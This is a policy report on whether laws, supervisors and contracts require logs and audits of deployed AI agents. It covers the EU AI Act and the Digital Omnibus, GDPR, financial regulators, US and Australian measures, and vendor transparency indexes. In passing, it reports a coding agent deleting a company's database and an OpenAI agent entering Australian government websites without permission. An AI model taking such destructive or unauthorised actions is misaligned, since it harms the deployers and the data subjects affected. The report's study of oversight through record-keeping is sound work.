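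| Who may read the data | Accident investigators; the FAA may not use voice recordings to punish crew | US: the owner, or others with consent or a court order. EU: authorities, for accident research | Depends on national law | The SEC, exchanges and FINRA, for regulation only |
| Evidence of benefit | Decades of use in investigations | Disputes settled, as with Toyota | Little so far, as few such cars are on the road | Individual cases, such as a $47 million fraud |

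The evidence mostly shows that recorders help find causes and culprits, not that they prevent harm. In the $47 million case, the SEC used the CAT to uncover a man allegedly trading ahead of large orders from his associate's employer. Flying has become far safer since 1958, and recorders surely contributed by showing engineers what to fix, but so did better engines, radar and training. Nobody compared similar airlines with and without recorders. The lack of a comparison matters less for auditability than it did for the insurers' inspections, because a recorder's main purpose is to establish what happened.

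These histories also make it hard to predict when a duty for AI agents might arrive. Dramatic failures helped bring about the rules in aviation and share trading, but the aviation rule failed twice because nobody could supply the device. Regulation 157 shows that legislators can act before the first accident if a company needs their permission to sell the product, but most companies that sell AI agents don't need such permission.

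### What would be different for AI agents

An AI agent has no fixed equipment comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder that a regulator could require. It runs on a harness that its developer can rewrite quickly, and it may act through systems belonging to several other companies. A rule for agents would have to specify the record instead of the equipment, as the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does when it prescribes which events brokers report, in what format and to whom. The rule would also need to specify who keeps a second copy, since the agent's own software can omit events.

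Many deployers are small. The SEC oversees about 3,300 brokers, all of them registered, and still needed twelve years to complete the CAT. Nobody has a list of all the firms that use AI agents, and a company the size of PocketOS could not easily design a compliant log itself. Regulation 157 suggests a way around this, because it puts the duty to build the recorder on the carmaker, not the driver. A similar rule could require companies like Cursor to supply agents with logging already switched on, though the deployer would still have to preserve the logs. (Which duties AI law already places on vendors and deployers is a separate matter.)

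Personal data appears in nearly every agent's records. A flight data recorder stores none, apart from what investigators can infer about the pilots, and Regulation 157 doesn't require the driver's name. An agent's trace is more like a cockpit voice recording, except that it also captures people who never agreed to be recorded, such as the customers whose emails the agent reads. The CAT dealt with personal data by separating actions from identities and letting regulators request an identity when they need it. That would work well for an agent that makes payments but less well for one that writes emails, because the text itself can identify people and may be what is in dispute. Limits on how records can be used, like those the pilots won, could make firms more willing to keep full traces, but a regulator's promise to respect such limits would not stop a court from ordering disclosure.

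Agents also change much faster than aircraft or stock exchanges. The American flight recorder rule stayed almost the same for 30 years, which was already too long for investigators. A detailed list of required fields for agents could be out of date within a year or two. The list in Regulation 157 should stay useful for longer because it concerns who was in control, not how the software works.

A short list for agents could cover the start and end of each task, every human approval or override, every handover to another agent and every failed safeguard, each with the time and the model version. It would also need tool calls and their arguments, since an agent can do many more kinds of things than a car on a motorway. Legislators could also copy the rule that the system may not start unless its recorder works. That would be a small burden for an agent that moves money or deletes data, although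 a broken log would then stop the customer's work too.

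## Which laws require records from deployed AI agents

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for AI agents it classes as high-risk, but nobody has to comply with that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, most binding duties to record what an agent does come from older rules on finance, employment and personal data.

### Logging under the AI Act

The Act gives duties to the deployer and to the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. It calls that company the "provider", but "vendor" is clearer because "provider" is easy to confuse with the model provider. For Cursor's coding agent, the vendor would be Cursor, not Anthropic.

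Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major changes to the system, the vendor's monitoring after the sale, and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

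Vendors of other high-risk systems have no such list. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls, human approvals or protection against tampering, so vendors have to decide which events are relevant. The European logging standard should eventually help them decide.

Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the deployer may have almost none, and if it runs on the deployer's own machines, the vendor may have none. Neither has to combine its logs with the other's or obtain the records of a third company such as Railway. The vendor must tell the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs, as datenschutz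 notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains.

A public authority that gives its reasons can demand access to the logs a vendor controls, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. An insurer, a business customer or an injured person gets no access under these provisions and would need a contract, a court order or some other law.

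The Act therefore imposes the first three of the four levels of requirement, but it sets a short retention period for records and lets only a narrow group read them. It seldom requires the fourth level, outside testing. Among the high-risk uses it lists by name, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and vendors of the other systems check their own compliance.

### Three agents under the Act

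The EU's AI Act has no special category for agents. The Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. An agent's purpose determines whether the logging duties apply.

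Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the logging duties apply in full to an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act exempts some narrow supporting tasks, but never a system that profiles people. If a rejected candidate complains in March 2028, the vendor must have built in logging, the employer must have kept the logs it controls, and an authority can ask to see the vendor's logs. An employer can't avoid this by splitting the work among several agents, because the Commission's draft guidelines count agents that feed information into one decision as a single system, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

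The logging duties don't cover an agent that writes code, because Annex III doesn't list software development. Even if PocketOS had been a European company and the duties had already applied, neither it nor Cursor would have had to keep a trace of the deletion. If a firm used a coding agent to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the duties would apply to the tool but not to the agent.

The third agent shops for a consumer, who asks for running shoes under €100. It buys a pair for €160. Shopping isn't on the list either, and the consumer isn't a deployer, because the Act leaves out personal, non-professional use. Since August 2026 the vendor has had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but that doesn't require a log. European payment law does require a record from the bank. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated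 the payment and recorded it accurately. That record would show €160 left the account, but not that the customer had set a limit of €100.

| | Screening job applicants | Writing code | Shopping for a consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Who must build in logging? | The vendor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who must keep logs for six months? | The vendor and the employer, each for what it controls | Nobody | Nobody |
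| Who can demand the logs under Article 21? | Public authorities | Nobody | Nobody |
| When do these duties start? | 2 December 2027 | Never, as the law stands | Never, as the law stands |

Many agents are sold for many purposes, and the same assistant may write code, buy shoes and read CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify such an agent by how its vendor presents it. If the vendor's advertising, terms and instructions describe a tool for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole system would count as high-risk. Excluding CV sorting in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it.

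On that reading, the logging duties could reach far more agents than the list in Annex III suggests, including general assistants used mostly for shopping. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Vendors could also easily avoid the duties by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their material.

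A deployer that puts an agent to a high-risk use the vendor has excluded takes on the vendor's duties. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants has changed the agent's intended purpose and must make sure that it logs properly. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and provide technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If it had, the employer has to build the logging alone. A small employer probably couldn't do that, and might not know that it had to.

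### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published the regulation in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. Holistic AI's *Article 113* has the amended timetable.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Start now | Delay |
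|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reason was that technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. None of the Omnibus's 43 amendments to the Act rewrites Articles 12, 19, 21 or 26, so the logging duties for recruitment and the other listed uses are unchanged.

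The Act's record-keeping requirements could become weaker for AI in products. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12, 19 and 21. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to machinery law by August 2028. Both changes are supposed to preserve the level of protection, and neither affects the three agents above.

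The exemption for older systems may matter more. If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals, which explain the law, the exemption also covers every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its first recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same design without logging in 2029. Public authorities that deploy these systems have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

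Exempting older systems until their design changes significantly would be a large loophole for most software, but it is probably a smaller one for agents because vendors change them so often. A new model, new tools or a new way of ranking candidates could each count as a significant change, although a vendor might argue that a routine model update doesn't change the design. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave old agents unchanged, which is rarely a good idea when people keep finding ways to attack them.

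The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement in one respect, by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose vendor also developed the underlying model. That would include OpenAI's Codex but not Cursor running on an Anthropic model, which national authorities still oversee. The AI Office can order such a company to give access to its system, explain it and retain all the data needed to check compliance. It can also inspect offices, copy records and appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

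These powers cover all four levels of requirement, but the AI Office may use them only to check compliance with the Act. Because the Act requires so little of a coding agent, the Office couldn't normally demand a trace just to find out why the agent deleted a database. It also cannot pass what it collects to an insurer for use in a claim.

"Agentic AI" appears once in the Omnibus, in a list of technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover. The list determines who may assess an agent when the law requires an outside assessment, but it doesn't itself require one.

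The fines may be too small to persuade small firms to keep logs. The maximum fine for breaking the logging rules is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms. The careless firm in the earlier example gained $45,000 a year by keeping no logs. If its turnover is $2 million, the largest possible fine is $60,000, so the fine alone would change its decision only if an authority caught it in more than three years out of four. The Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect gives vendors some further reason to keep logs.

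### How data protection law limits the logs

An agent's log usually contains personal data, such as the name of the employee who approved an action, the text of customers' emails or a candidate's work history. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to this data. A firm may collect personal data only for a specific purpose, may keep only what that purpose requires, and must delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. The GDPR sets no general fixed retention period.

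A firm also needs a legal ground for keeping the data. From December 2027 the AI Act will provide one for recruitment agents, since the GDPR allows firms to process data that another law obliges them to keep. A company that logs a coding or shopping agent has no such obligation, so it would usually rely on its "legitimate interests", such as investigating mistakes, and must weigh them against the interests of the people whose data is in the log. The company would find it hard to justify keeping every prompt forever in case it becomes useful.

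The AI Act provides for conflicts with data protection law. Articles 19 and 26(6) both set a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The Omnibus repeated that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR. If the two conflicted, data protection law would take precedence.

In practice, the GDPR and the AI Act seldom need to conflict over the first six months of log retention. A candidate can't normally force an employer to erase a log that the AI Act requires it to keep, because the right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. It is harder to decide how much text to log and what to do with the logs after six months. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging of relevant events, and it would be difficult to argue that every word of every CV is a relevant event.

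A recruitment log could contain an application number, the time, the model version, the score, the reviewer's name and a hash of the CV. The employer could store the CV elsewhere, with tighter access and its own deletion date. A leak of the log would then do less harm, but the log would still be personal data in the employer's hands, because anyone with the key linking numbers to names could identify the candidates. Once the CV was deleted, nobody could use the hash to find out whether the agent had misread it.

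A sensible compromise is to delete the text early in ordinary cases and keep it longer after a complaint or an accident, as Germany does with data from automated cars. The AI Act's wording allows this approach but doesn't require it, so firms may delete too much if they are cautious or too little if they are careless.

The Omnibus's limits on sensitive data could hinder outside audits. Firms may use data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, but they must not let other parties access it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An employer could show an auditor the results of its bias check, but apparently not the data behind them. The auditor would have to trust the employer's figures or find another way to test the agent.

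Unlike the AI Act's logging articles, the GDPR also lets a rejected candidate ask the employer for a copy of their personal data, which could include the agent's score. An employer that logs a recruitment agent should therefore expect candidates to read parts of the record.

### Financial supervisors

A financial supervisor can require records without any law on AI, because its rules already cover what a firm does, whether a person or software does it. Suppose an American broker's AI agent emails a customer a recommendation, the customer replies to accept it, and the agent places the order. The SEC's record-keeping rules require the broker to keep business communications, including both emails, for three years. The broker must also record the order's terms and the time it was entered, and report the order to the Consolidated Audit Trail.

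The SEC also requires brokers to store these records in a system that either prevents changes or keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, so that someone can recreate the original. The AI Act has no comparable rule.

The SEC wrote its recordkeeping rules around the business a broker does. They clearly cover an email an AI agent sends to a customer and an order it places, but it is unclear whether they cover the documents the agent read, the tools it called or a draft it discarded. A regulator could therefore prove what the customer received and when, and still not know why the agent chose that investment.

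FINRA also requires brokers to supervise their business, and it has told them that this applies when they use AI. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents' multi-step tasks can be hard to trace, and suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. The report creates no new duties, but a broker that ignored it might find it harder to convince an examiner that its supervision was reasonable.

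The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and cover agents. MAS wants firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how serious the risks are and apply controls from development to retirement. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers a firm's compliance when it judges how well the firm manages risk.

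Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), made the most direct demand for auditability. APRA supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how a group of the largest were using AI, and it published its findings in an April 2026 letter to the whole industry. APRA found that firms had not adapted their identity and access systems to agents. It saw little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incident reporting. Many internal auditors lacked the skills to assess agents, and firms relied on occasional sample checks even though models change over time.

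APRA told firms to make arrangements with suppliers that provide "sufficient transparency, auditability and assurance over AI services". It also wants controls on agents' work, continuous monitoring and internal auditors who can assess agents independently. It did not mention logs or say how long firms should keep records. A bank would have to work out what records "auditability" requires and then persuade its supplier to provide them.

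The letter is guidance, and APRA wrote in its announcement that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". But it also threatened enforcement against firms that manage AI risks badly, and it can act on that threat because its existing standards are binding. One of these standards requires a firm's contracts with its most important suppliers to give APRA access to documents and data about the service. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, followed with an open letter on 8 May that made similar points, according to Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*.

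| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SEC record-keeping rules | Binding | Business communications and orders, stored so that nobody can alter them unnoticed |
| FINRA supervision rule | Binding | Reasonable supervision, with no list of agent records |
| FINRA 2026 oversight report | Guidance | Consider how to track agents' actions and decisions |
| MAS proposed guidelines | Guidance | An inventory of AI uses, risk assessments and controls |
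| APRA letter | Guidance, backed by binding standards | Auditability of AI services, continuous monitoring |
| ASIC letter | Guidance | Much the same message as APRA's |

Guidance is closer to a binding rule in finance than elsewhere. A bank meets its supervisor regularly and needs its continued approval, so it is likely to treat the supervisor's expectations almost as orders. APRA's letter could also affect insurance indirectly, because APRA supervises insurers, some of which already use AI to sort claims. An insurer that has to obtain auditability from its own suppliers will learn what it costs and how useful it is, which might make the insurer more willing to require it from policyholders.

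### American states and the federal government

The United States has no general federal law that requires deployers to keep records of AI agents. The strongest record-keeping duties are in state and city employment rules.

California regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the applicant information that went in and the decisions that came out. The AI Act's minimum, which will apply to European employers with recruitment agents from December 2027, is six months. The California regulations cover inputs and results, so they may not require records of every step an agent took in between.

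New York City bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so somebody has to keep the tool's results. It doesn't cover whether an agent exceeded its permissions or sent a candidate's details to the wrong person.

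Since January 2026, the Texas attorney general has been able to demand information from developers and deployers about an AI system's purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring. This gives the attorney general access to whatever records a company has, but it doesn't require the company to keep a trace.

California's law on frontier AI, the best-known of the new state laws, has also been in force since January 2026 and applies mainly to model developers. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law is aimed at catastrophic risks, so the deletion at PocketOS would not have qualified as a critical safety incident. PocketOS itself would have had no duties under the law. None of these state laws would have required anyone to keep a record of what Cursor's agent did.

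Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage state legislators from passing new AI laws. General employment rules like California's might be harder to challenge than a law written only for AI.

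Federal agencies have done more through standards and investigations than through rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, began work on standards for AI agents in early 2026. One question is how to identify an agent and tie its actions to the person who authorised them, which is what the investigator of Zhao's press email needed to do. Regulators, insurers and buyers could refer to such a standard instead of writing their own.

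The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena can obtain existing records, but it doesn't require the thousands of companies that deploy agents to start keeping logs. But if the FTC found that a company had promised customers logs or safeguards it didn't have, a settlement could require years of record-keeping and outside assessments, as the agency's privacy settlements often do.

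Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. A compromise might combine federal duties with limits on state laws. If those duties applied only to model developers, deployers could have fewer obligations than they have in California today.

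### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites without permission, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has said this was unintentional. The government learned of it only in September, from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

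Australia is a good test of whether incidents lead to legal duties, because the government was both the victim and the legislator. It responded quickly. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by 25 September the government was considering laws from 2027 that might make AI companies report security breaches. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026) and *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) both described plans for a new regulator, and Information Age reported that there would be "significant penalties".

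The review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents involved in cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another option is a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether missing records delayed the discovery.

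A duty to report also differs from a duty to keep records. OpenAI could have met a 72-hour deadline with a short message that its agent had entered a government portal. But OpenAI would have needed a trace to explain how the agent got in and what it read, and the government would have needed its own server logs to check that explanation. Reporting duties create some pressure to keep logs, since a company can't report what it never noticed. But unless the law also requires logging, a company that logs little will notice less and have less to report.

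The Medicare breach therefore led to a firm political commitment within five months, but it has not yet led to a legal duty. An ordinary incident would probably achieve less, because a government can ignore it much more easily than a breach of a national health system by one of the world's best-known AI companies. No government announced a new law because of the PocketOS deletion, for example.

### Delays before the law applies

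One argument against relying on regulation is that these laws tend to be delayed. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk systems. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the missed deadline played a key role in the rapid passage of the Omnibus, and that more than 110 European businesses were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause. They got a 16-month pause for the uses in Annex III. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before any company had to comply. The first American flight recorder rules had a similar history.

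The objection seriously weakens any forecast that treats the December 2027 date as certain. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it became law in July 2026, so the EU could pass another delay in less than a year. The Commission's reasons for the delay, late standards and unprepared authorities, could easily recur.

The argument that the AI Act's logging duties will disappear is weaker. European legislators could have changed any part of the Act, and businesses were pressing for relief, yet they left the logging articles unchanged. They also chose fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready. Keeping logs costs less than meeting the Act's other demands, such as managing the quality of training data, so companies have less reason to fight it.

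The objection also doesn't apply to rules already in force. American brokers have to preserve an agent's emails and orders, and Californian employers have to keep data from automated hiring for four years. These duties are old or narrow, and attracted far less lobbying than a general law on AI. They also cover only part of what an agent does, and leave out coding and shopping agents almost entirely.

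The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after they are sold. AI recruitment agents must start logging three months later. If that guidance and the logging standard are late again, the EU is considerably more likely to postpone the logging deadline again.

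## Whether business customers and consumers insist on audits

The EU's logging duties don't cover coding and shopping agents, so the customer may be the only one who can demand records of them in advance. Large companies employ people to make such demands, but consumers usually accept the terms a product's maker offers.

### Buying an agent for a business

Suppose a company wants to use HubSpot's Breeze, a set of agents for business tasks, to answer customer enquiries. Its security team would usually start by sending HubSpot a questionnaire about encryption, passwords, backups and past breaches. HubSpot would fill it in itself, so the answers would have the same weakness as the form in the Travelers lawsuit.

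The team would then ask for certificates and audit reports. HubSpot can offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's general controls over its service. American software buyers routinely ask for these reports, but Zeltser notes that they leave out risks specific to agents, such as unauthorized actions. The security firm PacketLabs has also tried to break into Breeze. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no public account of the firm's methods or results, though a large buyer could perhaps read them under a confidentiality agreement.

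Next, lawyers for both sides agree on which logs the vendor keeps, for how long, and whether the customer may inspect them. Small customers generally have to accept the standard terms. Finally, a manager approves the purchase, sometimes with conditions. Whether the agent needs a person's approval to act may matter more than anything in the vendor's paperwork. Breeze requires that approval by default, but the customer can set up agents that start automatically and act without it.

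The Index covers 30 prominent agents and relies on public information up to the end of 2025, plus some correspondence with developers. It lists a compliance standard, such as SOC 2, for 25 agents, but a safety report on the agent itself for only four. Vendors seem to produce the documents that purchasing departments ask for, which so far have probably been more about data security than about what agents do.

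### Contract clauses on logs and audits

Many European businesses already have a right to audit their agent vendors. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must sign a contract that lets the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, check its compliance, including by inspection. This usually applies to a vendor whose agent reads a customer's email. However, the right covers the protection of personal data, not whether the agent followed its instructions. Vendors also tend to offer an existing audit report instead of an inspection.

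Banks in the EU need a stronger clause. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for technology that supports a financial firm's critical or important functions to give the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A vendor that wants a bank to use its agent for payments therefore has to accept outside inspection. The Act doesn't specify what an agent's log must contain, so an inspector with full access might still find the log incomplete.

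Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses for AI, which a procurement group hosted by the European Commission updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to build in automatic logging and lets the buyer audit the supplier's compliance. The clauses bind a supplier only if a public body chooses to put them in its contract.

The clearest example of a buyer demanding tests is the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the US government. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and explicitly covers agents. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments of the language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change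 that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its output markedly worse.

This amounts to outside testing, the most demanding of the four levels, with the customer as the tester. The notice period also helps with test results going out of date. But the clause refers to assessing the language model, and a test of the model alone would miss a badly stored token or an excessive permission. At PocketOS, such a test might have shown that the model sometimes guesses, but not that a guess could delete the database.

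GSA appears to have loosened its requirements for records. Its June draft would have made vendors preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after an incident and, on request, supply documents such as system cards (a developer's reports on a system's abilities and risks), according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention the 90-day rule. In the final version, vendors show compliance through subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

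A change to the definition of outputs could matter as much. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that under the proposed clause, everything the model generated while performing the contract counted as government data. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information". Much of an agent's trace could fit that description. If so, an agency could not claim that part as its own data and would need another contract term to obtain it.

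The clause also covers only what the government itself buys. It generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, so a supplier like PocketOS could probably sell software to an agency and let a coding agent maintain it without triggering the clause. GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its ordinary regulations and can withdraw it before any formal rule exists.

GSA can impose these terms partly because of its size. According to Wiley, the clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, which few private customers could achieve. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure when they renew a contract, so that they get notice of a new model along with access to it and time to test it. That seems a realistic request even for a medium-sized firm, because it costs the vendor much less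 than an inspection.

### Logs as a paid extra

A contract can give a customer access only to logs that exist. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions, and another six summarize the model's reasoning but don't show detailed tool calls. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they have reached a limit. For many of the business products, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

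Model providers sell better records to larger customers. OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 introduced compliance interfaces that let customers on their enterprise plans copy conversations and other usage data into their own archives. These copies are more useful than a page of past chats on the provider's website because the provider can't alter them later. But they contain only what the provider's system recorded, so the customer may still need a log from a company such as Railway.

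When providers charge extra for logs, the customers least able to investigate an incident often have the worst records. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for about 25 organisations. The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more expensive service with detailed logs. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have those logs and could not have found the same evidence. After criticism from officials and security specialists, Microsoft agreed to give ordinary customers more types of log at no extra charge, and extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

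Agent vendors could respond to a major incident in the same way. Microsoft changed its terms within weeks, far faster than any legislature could have. However, the victim was the American government, one of Microsoft's most important customers, and Microsoft already sold the better logs as a product. A few complaints from firms like PocketOS would have much less effect on a vendor that had not yet built such logs.

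### What businesses say and what they deploy

Surveys show that businesses worry about AI agents, but not that they refuse to buy unaudited ones. Trout and colleagues cite four findings that seem relevant, including the two discussed earlier about governance and underwriters.

Over 90 per cent of business leaders want insurance tailored to the risks of advanced AI, according to a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body. The survey asked 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries about generative AI. The finding doesn't show that they want audits. A firm that wants to pass its risk to an insurer may well prefer a policy that doesn't require any, and Testudo advertises such a policy. The respondents also buy insurance for a living, so they may see the need for it more readily than their colleagues do.

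Deloitte's finding that only one firm in five has a mature system for governing autonomous agents comes from a survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. Respondents rated their own companies and may have interpreted "mature" differently. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if companies think they are behind. But executives have little reason to understate the quality of their own governance, so the true share could be lower.

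In another survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation" because they feared errors and malfunctions. This is closer to evidence of what firms actually do. Yet companies' spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025. Both can be true if firms delayed the riskiest projects and rushed ahead with the rest.

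In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, 62 per cent said they were at least experimenting with agents, according to Staufer and colleagues. The gap between that figure and Deloitte's 20 per cent doesn't measure how many companies run agents without proper governance, because the samples differ and an experiment may involve one team and no live data. But the two results suggest that many companies try agents first and decide how to supervise them later.

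The products that businesses buy are further evidence of this. At least six platforms in the Index let customers deploy agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes and finish the task with no person involved. A more useful survey would ask purchasing managers whether they had rejected an agent in the past year because its vendor would not provide logs or allow an audit, and what they bought instead.

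### What vendors disclose without being asked

Buyers who don't negotiate have to rely on what vendors publish. The Index shows that disclosure falls steeply as the information gets closer to what an auditor would want.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| A reward scheme or procedure for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
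| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety reports are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also build the underlying models. For most other agents, the buyer would have to infer how the agent behaves from tests of another company's model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four have published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

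Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was 66 per cent for business agents, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because business vendors often share documents privately with serious buyers. Some gaps could also be mistakes, since only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. The first edition of the Index, from 2024, used different criteria and covered more systems, so comparing the two editions doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

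The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build AI models on whether they disclose 100 items, such as where they got their training data, how they tested the model and what they know about its use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The fall looks worse than it was. The 2025 index changed its items and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four did badly. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the four new ones may account for roughly half of the drop.

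Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon's fell by only two, and the stricter items alone could explain that smaller drop.

The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may reward openness, but three companies are not much evidence, and Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as business-focused, was in the middle group. Wan and colleagues think the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

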